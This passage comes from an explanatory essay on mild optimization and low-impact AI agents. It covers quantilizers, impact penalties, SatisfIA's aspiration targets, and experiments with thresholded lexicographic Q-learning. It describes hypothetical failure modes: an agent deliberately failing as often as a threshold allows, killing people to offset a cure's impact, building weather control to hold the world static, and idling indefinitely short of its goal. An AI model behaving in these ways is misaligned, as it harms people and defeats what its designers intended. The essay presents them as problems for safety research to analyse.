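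The usual form of random choice is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected result and picks at random from the top fraction, say 1 per cent. If one action in a million in the base distribution is disastrous, the quantilizer then picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times. But a base distribution of every possible sequence of movements would be a poor choice for the paperclip agent, because few of those sequences end with the agent standing still. It would almost certainly do something arbitrary after the tenth paperclip.

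### Offsetting, stasis and chaos

Arbital's article on low impact describes three ways in which minimizing change could go wrong. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) relates the main difficulties to basic design decisions and concludes that important difficulties remain. Having the agent meet a threshold for success before it minimizes impact helps with some of these failures and makes others worse.

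The first problem with minimizing impact is offsetting. An agent that must cure cancer with the least impact kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was before the cure. A threshold only stops the agent from undoing what the primary goal includes. If the goal is to have ten paperclips on Friday, the agent can't melt them down on Thursday, but it can lock them in a drawer so that they don't affect anyone, and then melt them down on Saturday.

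Success itself may also count as impact. Suppose a plan is certain to work and its only impact, 1 unit, comes from the paperclips existing. The agent can lower its expected impact to 0.9 by following the plan nine times in ten and otherwise doing nothing. Its chance of success is then 0.90, so it deliberately fails as often as the threshold allows.

Exempting everything that follows from success from the impact measure would exempt too much. Arbital gives the example of an agent that has to paint cars pink and uses tiny machines that go on copying themselves after the cars are pink. If all the consequences of pink cars are exempt, so are the machines. Arbital also considers exempting only the effects that most ways of doing the job would cause, such as people noticing the colour. This rule fails too, because an agent that shuts down a nuclear plant should release less radioactivity than is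 typical. The designer can list the acceptable effects by hand, but would then have to decide which effects are good, and a measure of low impact was meant to avoid that decision.

The second failure is stasis, where the agent works to hold the world to its baseline. In Arbital's most extreme example, it spreads across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been. The threshold contributes to this problem because it forces the agent to act. An agent free to do nothing would match the do-nothing world exactly, but the paperclip agent has to run its machine, which stirs the air and alters the weather. If this leaves an expected difference of 5 units, and a weather-control system would remove it while adding a difference of only 2, the agent builds the system.

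If the baseline restarts at every step, the agent gets no credit for correcting earlier disturbances. But Arbital notes that the agent could set up weather control during its first job so that its later jobs would disturb the weather less.

The third failure comes from chaotic systems, in which tiny causes have large effects. If any movement rearranges the whole atmosphere within a year, every plan may have the same enormous impact. The second criterion then can't distinguish between the plans that do enough, and the agent's behaviour is undefined again. It could deliberately cause a hurricane, because any other plan would also rearrange the atmosphere.

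Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only the effects the agent could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have foreseen it, so the breakfast counts as low impact. As in Armstrong's 2012 proposal, they describe the world by a huge number of coarse variables. They compare the probabilities of the variables' values with and without the AI, so small accidental effects are indistinguishable from noise.

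One concern raised on Arbital is that this rule might permit an agent to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Another problem is that a better forecaster can predict more consequences. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. The variables therefore have to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more readily on which changes are large than on which are good, and suggest counting a change as large if anyone considers it large.

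Some ways of measuring impact also let remote risks dominate the agent's choices. Arbital describes a proposed penalty, written on a whiteboard as a fraction, whose denominator could come very close to zero. The agent would have put all its effort into reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties. A threshold at least ensures that the paperclips come first, but once the agent has a plan that meets the threshold, it will still devote everything it can spare to those risks.

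### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, is developing agents that maximize nothing in the outside world. The agent gets a target, which the project calls an aspiration, for the expected total of some quantity. The simplest way to hit a target would be to toss a weighted coin between the policy that maximizes the quantity and the one that minimizes it. An agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature could do this by risking either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's basic algorithm looks for moderate actions instead:

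1. For each action, work out the range of expected totals that would still be possible after it, and aim as close to the target as that range allows.
2. Choose one action that aims at or below the target and one that aims at or above it.
3. Pick between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. When the result is known, set a new target at the same relative position in the new range as the old target had in the old one.

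The project illustrates this with a shopping trip. The agent can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the target is three apples on average. If the agent walks, it can average between 3 and 6 apples, so it aims for 3 and buys one pack. If it takes public transport, it can average between 2 and 4, and 3 is halfway between them. If it then arrives in time, its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5, so it buys one pack or two with equal probability. Its overall average by public transport is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

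Both ways of travelling meet the target exactly, so a second criterion can decide between them. If the agent wants a predictable result, it will walk.

Passing the target down also avoids one of the threshold version's weaknesses. In the earlier example of the colleague's coin, a target of 0.925 before the toss becomes 0.85 after tails, which plan Y meets. The agent keeps Y because it remembers its revised target instead of applying the 90 per cent test again.

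Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once, with a set of acceptable averages instead of a single target. For example, the agent might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent picks one action by any criterion, picks others to balance it, and makes the first as probable as the target allows. The method meets any feasible target if the agent's model of the world is correct, but it assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state.

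In this design, simple safety criteria can cause the extreme actions they are meant to prevent. SatisfIA describes an agent that must have 14 apples after a week and can harvest or eat at most six a day. If it tries to keep its target near the middle of the achievable range, it harvests six on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's harvest moderate, it does nothing for four days, harvests two on the fifth and then has to harvest six on each of the last two. Both criteria fail because they take only the next step into account.

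One of the project's more farsighted criteria is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, as the largest entropy it could give to the sequence of future states. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. Minimizing it discourages the agent from gaining control of machines it doesn't need and rewards it for switching off. But the measure is lowest when only one future is possible, and the agent could approach that by destroying whatever it might otherwise have affected.

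For this reason, the researchers advise against strictly minimizing any such criterion. They prefer a "softmin" rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). The loss is the action's score on the safety criteria, and β determines how strongly the agent favours low scores. One option they suggest is to set β so that the most likely action is a fixed number of times as likely as the least likely one.

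This rule can go badly wrong if one of the options is a disaster. With losses of 1, 5 and 1,000,000 and a ratio of 100 to 1, β is so small that the first two plans are almost equally likely, and the agent takes the third about one time in 200. The project also describes a safer version that first discards every option whose loss exceeds a limit. With a limit of 10, the agent would take the first plan 99 per cent of the time and never take the third.

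### Capping the second criterion too

The limit of 10 caps the second criterion. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the main argument for such a cap. Unlike an agent that is satisfied with fairly low impact, a strict minimizer has a reason to search for strange ways to reduce the "twentieth decimal place of the impact", and that search is likely to find any flaw in the measure.

For example, suppose 500 passing plans have a measured impact below 5, and one of them scores zero because of a flaw in the measure, though its true impact is a million. The strict minimizer always takes that plan, while an agent that chooses at random among plans scoring below 5 takes it one time in 500. This is a large improvement, but the second agent's true impact still averages at least 2,000, and over thousands of jobs it would almost certainly take the flawed plan at some point. If such flaws were common among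 the passing plans, choosing at random would hardly help.

The cap has to be a pass-or-fail test on a plan's expected impact, so that if the cap is 5, a plan with an expected impact of 4 needs no further work. If the designer instead rewarded the agent for keeping its impact below 5, the agent would keep trying to make this more certain, as the exact version does with its paperclips, and might build the weather-control system after all.

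Setting the cap isn't easy. Naiff and Goel describe how a designer might tune the weight of an impact penalty by starting so high that the agent does nothing, then reducing the weight until the agent does its job. A designer could loosen a cap in the same way. Naiff and Goel warn that there may be no setting at which the agent is both safe and useful, and that people may not notice when they have passed the safe range.

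Many plans will meet both limits, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. A third criterion without a cap would bring back the original problem. If the agent takes the first plan its search finds, its behaviour depends on how the search program is written. If it takes the plan that requires the least effort, it could end up handing the job to another AI. The agent could also ask its operators to choose. Arbital suggests that a good impact measure would help with this even if the agent didn't minimize impact, because operators could use it to list a plan's largest effects and check them.

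Random choice leaves the agent nothing to optimize, provided that it can't alter the distribution it draws from. Human behaviour is a natural choice for that distribution. Suppose that when people make ten paperclips, they use methods that pass both tests 60 per cent of the time. If the agent draws only from those methods, each becomes 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely as before. The agent would therefore use a disastrous method less than two times in a million if people use it once in a million. Of all the rules that always pass both tests, this one also has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from human behaviour, so random choice and imitation lead to the same design.

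The protection weakens as the job gets harder. If only one human attempt in a million would pass, an attempt that does pass can become a million times as likely, which makes the limit on disasters useless. Arbital describes a related problem with quantilizers, which may fall short when good results are very unlikely to begin with. An agent like this is better suited to easy jobs, such as making paperclips, than to hard ones, such as curing cancer.

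A cap on impact also changes what the agent does when someone gets in its way. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* objects that a threshold agent would "use everything it has" to stop a rival who made its threshold hard to reach. If a thief keeps taking the paperclips, every plan that still passes may involve a fight, and the agent can only use a second criterion to choose the least disruptive one. If impact is capped at 5, no plan passes once defending the paperclips would take more than that, so the agent gives up, as Armstrong wanted. The thief then only has to raise the impact the job requires from 4.9 to 5.1 to make the agent abandon it.

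## What have tests of agents built this way shown?

Agents with a threshold on one objective can learn to do simple jobs with few side effects, but they often learn slowly, and some never finish the job. They also choose wrongly when their estimates are slightly too high. The evidence comes from experiments published between 2018 and 2024, mostly in small simulated worlds such as mazes. None of the experiments offered the agent a trade, falsified its estimates to steer it towards a particular choice, or let it build a successor, so they show how the design performs when nobody is trying to exploit it.

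### Capping a learned estimate

The agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for this, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The estimate is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards

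r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)

where r is the reward the agent has just received and γ is the discount factor. This update rests on the Bellman equation, by which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it.

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a version of Q-learning that Gábor and others proposed in 1998, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each objective and has a threshold t for the primary one. It chooses an action in three steps:

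1. Replace each action's primary estimate Q₁ with min(t, Q₁).
2. Keep the actions for which this number is highest.
3. Among those, take the action with the best estimate on the next objective, such as low impact.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and t is 0.9. The primary estimates for plans A, B and C are 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. All three are capped at 0.9, so the agent picks A, which has the lowest impact. This is the threshold version. If the agent instead gets a reward for each paperclip, Q₁ is an expected number of paperclips and the rule is the expected-value version. To build the exact version, a designer would have to stop the rewards after the tenth paperclip and leave the estimates uncapped.

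### A threshold in every state

The algorithm applies its threshold again in every state, so it can miss a target for the whole job. Suppose the agent has to fetch wire and then make paperclips. Each stage has a quick method that works 90 per cent of the time and a disruptive one that always works, and the designer wants the whole job to succeed 90 per cent of the time.

When the agent decides how to fetch the wire, it assumes that it will then make the paperclips by the method that always works. It therefore values the quick way of fetching at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which meets the threshold. Once it has the wire, the quick way of making paperclips is also worth 0.9, which meets the threshold again. The agent uses the quick method both times and succeeds only 81 per cent of the time. With ten such stages, it would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. Li and Czarnecki warn that these policies can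 be "arbitrarily bad" even when a policy exists that meets the threshold from every state.

The usual recursive equation fails here because it assumes the agent takes the best next action for the primary objective, while this agent accepts any action that is good enough.

Gábor's update fixes this example by capping each estimate before passing it back to the previous state. Having the wire is now worth only 0.9, so the quick way of fetching it is worth 0.81 and fails the test. The agent therefore fetches the wire by the disruptive method and reaches 90 per cent overall.

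But the capped update makes the opposite mistake elsewhere. Suppose one way of fetching wire yields good wire half the time, which guarantees success, and otherwise yields poor wire, which gives a 0.8 chance. The overall chance is 0.9, which is enough. The capped update counts good wire as only 0.9 and arrives at

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85

so the agent may reject a method that meets the threshold. As Li and Czarnecki point out, the capped update can only give a lower bound on the right value, and the algorithm treats that bound as if it were exact.

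Caps also leave little room for error when a neural network supplies the estimates. For example, suppose a car gets −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of −0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. In a safe state, the capped estimate should be exactly −0.5. If the network's estimate for the next state is more than about 0.005 too low, the current state's estimate will be too low as well. Li and Czarnecki therefore dropped the fixed threshold and let their driving agent take any action whose estimated value was within a set amount of the best. It learned to yield and change lanes at intersections, and could then drive on a ring road without further training.

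Another problem is that Q counts only future rewards. An agent with a threshold of ten paperclips that has already made six will treat four more as too few, and will aim for ten more, or sixteen in all. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that adds the rewards so far to each estimate before it compares actions. The agent has to include those past rewards in its description of the current state. It also has to include the time, because discounting changes how much the remaining rewards add to the total.

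### Agents that never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found a more basic failure than missing a target by a few percentage points. In their example, the agent's primary objective is to reach a goal in a small maze, and its secondary objective is to avoid penalty tiles. The agent can reach the goal in two moves by crossing a penalty tile, or in four moves by a detour that avoids penalty tiles.

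Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. A first move straight ahead is worth 0.9, and a first move onto the detour is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the threshold is 1, every move except the last is worth less than that, so the agent considers only the primary objective and walks over the penalty tile.

If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.72, the detour meets it. But once the agent is next to the goal, stepping onto the goal is worth 1, and walking into the edge of the maze, which leaves the agent in place, is worth 0.9. Both actions meet the threshold and neither touches a penalty tile, so the agent has no reason to finish. It can stay there indefinitely, because it could always reach the goal on the next step.

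Using low impact as the second criterion would make this worse. The agent in the maze is indifferent between finishing and waiting, but a paperclip agent with this criterion would prefer to wait. If there is no discounting and the wire will still be there tomorrow, waiting leaves its chance of success unchanged and causes no impact today, and it would reason the same way tomorrow. An earlier test of the algorithm had not revealed the problem, probably because the secondary objective there was to save time, which gave the agent a reason to finish.

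Slack doesn't solve the problem either. The slack has to be less than 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to make the agent step onto the goal, but at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 to allow the detour at the start. Tercan and Prabhu show that no slack meets both conditions unless γ is below about 0.62, and designers usually set γ close to 1.

A related problem arises in a longer maze with four rows of penalty tiles, where the first and last rows carry heavier penalties than the middle two. Avoiding each row takes two extra moves, so a sensible agent might go around the heavy rows and cross the light ones. Neither a fixed threshold nor a fixed slack produces this route. A threshold low enough to allow the first detour also allows all the later ones, and a slack large enough to allow the last detour also allows all the earlier ones.

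Two attempted repairs did not work well. In one, the agent based its estimates on the action it would actually take next instead of the best one, and its policy kept oscillating. In the other, the secondary objective had its own threshold, and the agent returned to the primary objective after reaching it. This partly worked, but the results depended heavily on how the two thresholds were set.

A more successful repair drops the stored estimates. The agent runs a whole episode, adds up its rewards and compares the primary total with the threshold. If the total falls short, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise it. Once the total passes the threshold, the algorithm improves the secondary objective, but only through changes that should not reduce the primary one. An adjustable angle sets how cautious these changes are.

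In a maze where avoiding penalty tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of 100 episodes. In a maze where reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 did. In a third test, the agent had to find the right fruit at the end of a branching path, given six nutrients in order of priority. The older algorithm, thresholded Q-learning, failed, and the new method worked only with a suitable angle. Such agents can therefore learn tasks on which the older algorithm fails, but six failures in ten runs on a small maze is a poor record. Tercan and Prabhu used a very simple learning algorithm and expect more stable ones to do better.

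The repaired agent applies its threshold once, to the whole episode. Doing the same protected the threshold agent from the trades over a colleague's coin toss.

A Q-learning agent that applies the threshold only when choosing an action would still pay to lock in the less reliable plan, because it would expect to abandon that plan after tails. A well-trained repaired agent would refuse both the trader's offers. An experimenter could run this test in a world no larger than the mazes.

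### Bottles, boxes and doors

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiments closest to the capped design. It compares agents that had a task reward and a separate impact penalty with an ordinary Q-learning agent that had only the task reward. It tests rules that place thresholds on the task, on impact or on both.

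The impact penalty depends on how far the world is from its starting state. Each step away from that state adds to the penalty and each step back subtracts from it, so closing a door cancels the penalty for having opened it. The researchers scored the agents by a separate measure of what the researchers really wanted, which the agents never saw.

There were four small grid worlds:

- In two of them, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one whenever it carries two. It can pick up a dropped bottle in one world, but in the other the bottle breaks.
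- In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes longer.
- In the fourth, the agent can walk around some doors in ten moves, go through them and leave them open in six, or go through and close them behind it in eight. The designers wanted the eight-move route.

The rule that did best first brings impact within a threshold and then maximizes the task without a cap, which reverses the order of the capped design. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about an agent that puts a capped task first. An episode also ends when the agent delivers its bottles or reaches the goal, so the agent could not keep acting after it had done enough. These worlds also contain no other people whose harmless changes an agent might try to undo, as the robot in the sushi restaurant did.

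*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) used the same four worlds to test whether a smooth curve would work better than a threshold. The most successful rule converts each objective's estimate x into ln(x + 1) if x is positive and 1 − e^(−x) if x is negative, then adds the results. A gain of 3 counts as about 1.4 and a loss of 3 as about −19, so the agent usually puts avoiding a large loss first, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a small loss.

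The table gives average scores during 5,000 training episodes with the original rewards. Higher is better.

| World | Threshold on impact | Smooth curve | Best of the five rules tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 2.55 | 5.57 | 5.57 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 26.40 | 27.44 | 29.55 |
| Box | 10.91 | 11.06 | 11.06 |
| Doors | 4.51 | 4.31 | 8.63 |

The smooth rule has a clear advantage over the threshold rule only where bottles break. After training, the two rules performed almost equally well, so they differ mainly in how many mistakes the agent makes while learning. This matters for an agent that learns on the job. The threshold rule may slow learning because it gives the task no weight whenever no action seems to keep impact within the limit. An agent that is still making random moves will often be in that position, with no reason to deliver anything.

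Smith and colleagues also repeated each test with the task reward or the impact penalty multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. Over the 36 combinations of world and scale, the smooth rule scored higher than the threshold rule in 23, often by a small margin, but neither was reliable. When the impact penalty in the box world was a tenth of its original size, all five rules scored about −15. When it was 100 times its original size, the threshold rule still scored 10.67 there, while the smooth rule fell to 2.97. A designer who chooses the smooth rule doesn't have to set a threshold, but still has to choose the units for measuring impact.

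Like the threshold version, the smooth rule can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, because it applies its curves to the agent's average returns rather than to each possible outcome. If it applied the curves to each outcome and then averaged the results, the agent would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

### Strict priority without a cap

Strict priorities without a threshold are easier to learn, as expected from the earlier result that a lexicographic decision process can have a policy that is best from every state. Skalse and colleagues prove that their Q-learning algorithms converge to a lexicographically best policy under several conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its tolerance for ties must be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in any state, so in effect it treats only exactly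 equal actions as tied. The designer generally can't know that smallest difference in advance.

They then compared their algorithms with three that maximize reward within a safety constraint, using tasks where safety comes first and reward second. Each algorithm ran ten times on each task.

In a test where a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe zone, the lexicographic Q-learning agent earned the most reward of the safer agents. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent one time in ten, the same agent was the safest of all but earned no reward. Giving safety strict priority can have this result, because an agent that stays well away from unsafe squares may never approach the goal. Two lexicographic agents that adjusted their policies directly earned the most reward at about the same level of safety as two of the constrained agents.

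The third task was to drive through a busy intersection. None of the agents learned to avoid collisions better than an agent that moves at random, but they did learn to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent pursues its second objective when the first is too difficult. Whether it is graceful depends on the order of the objectives. A paperclip agent that can't learn to make paperclips would still minimize its impact, which is harmless, but a car that can't learn to drive safely would still try to reach its destination.

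### Averages and overestimates

Q-learning stores average returns, which can leave out information a capped agent needs. An agent that caps only the average number of paperclips can't tell how often a plan fails, as with the long shot in the expected-value version.

Vamplew and colleagues demonstrated a similar error with an agent that combined three objectives using a non-linear formula. One action produced either of two results, each worth 9 by that formula, but the average of the two results was worth only 5. The other action was always worth 7. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, the agent settled on the worse action, the one worth 7, in all but one trial.

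The same error occurred in a world without chance events, because the agent chose at random between two equally good actions, which made its own results unpredictable. Always breaking ties the same way prevented the error in up to 30 per cent of all trials but didn't eliminate it. An agent that deliberately chooses at random among satisfactory plans would have this problem too. Vamplew and colleagues suggest having the agent learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, so that a paperclip agent could calculate its actual chance of reaching ten.

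Their other experiment measured how much harm overestimates do. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is often too high by luck. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, an agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights still makes the right choice, but an agent with a threshold may not, because the error can push an action that should fail above the threshold.

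The test used ten ways for a submarine to search for treasure, some of which took longer but found more. Under the threshold rule, the best search was the one that found the most treasure within a time limit. In one example, the limit was 13 units of time, and a search that took 14 units ranked eighth of the ten. When the researchers made every estimate 2.5 units too favourable, that search seemed to take 11.5 units and moved into first place.

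They repeated the test 1,000 times for each size of error, with a different limit each time. The threshold rule made many wrong choices even with the smallest errors, and nearly all its choices were wrong with larger ones. The weighted sum made no mistakes. When the errors varied at random from one search to another, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but it was still much more reliable than the threshold rule.

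The errors in this experiment were either uniform or random. Someone who wanted the submarine to take the 14-unit search could get it to do so with a smaller error in a single estimate, by making that search seem one unit shorter.
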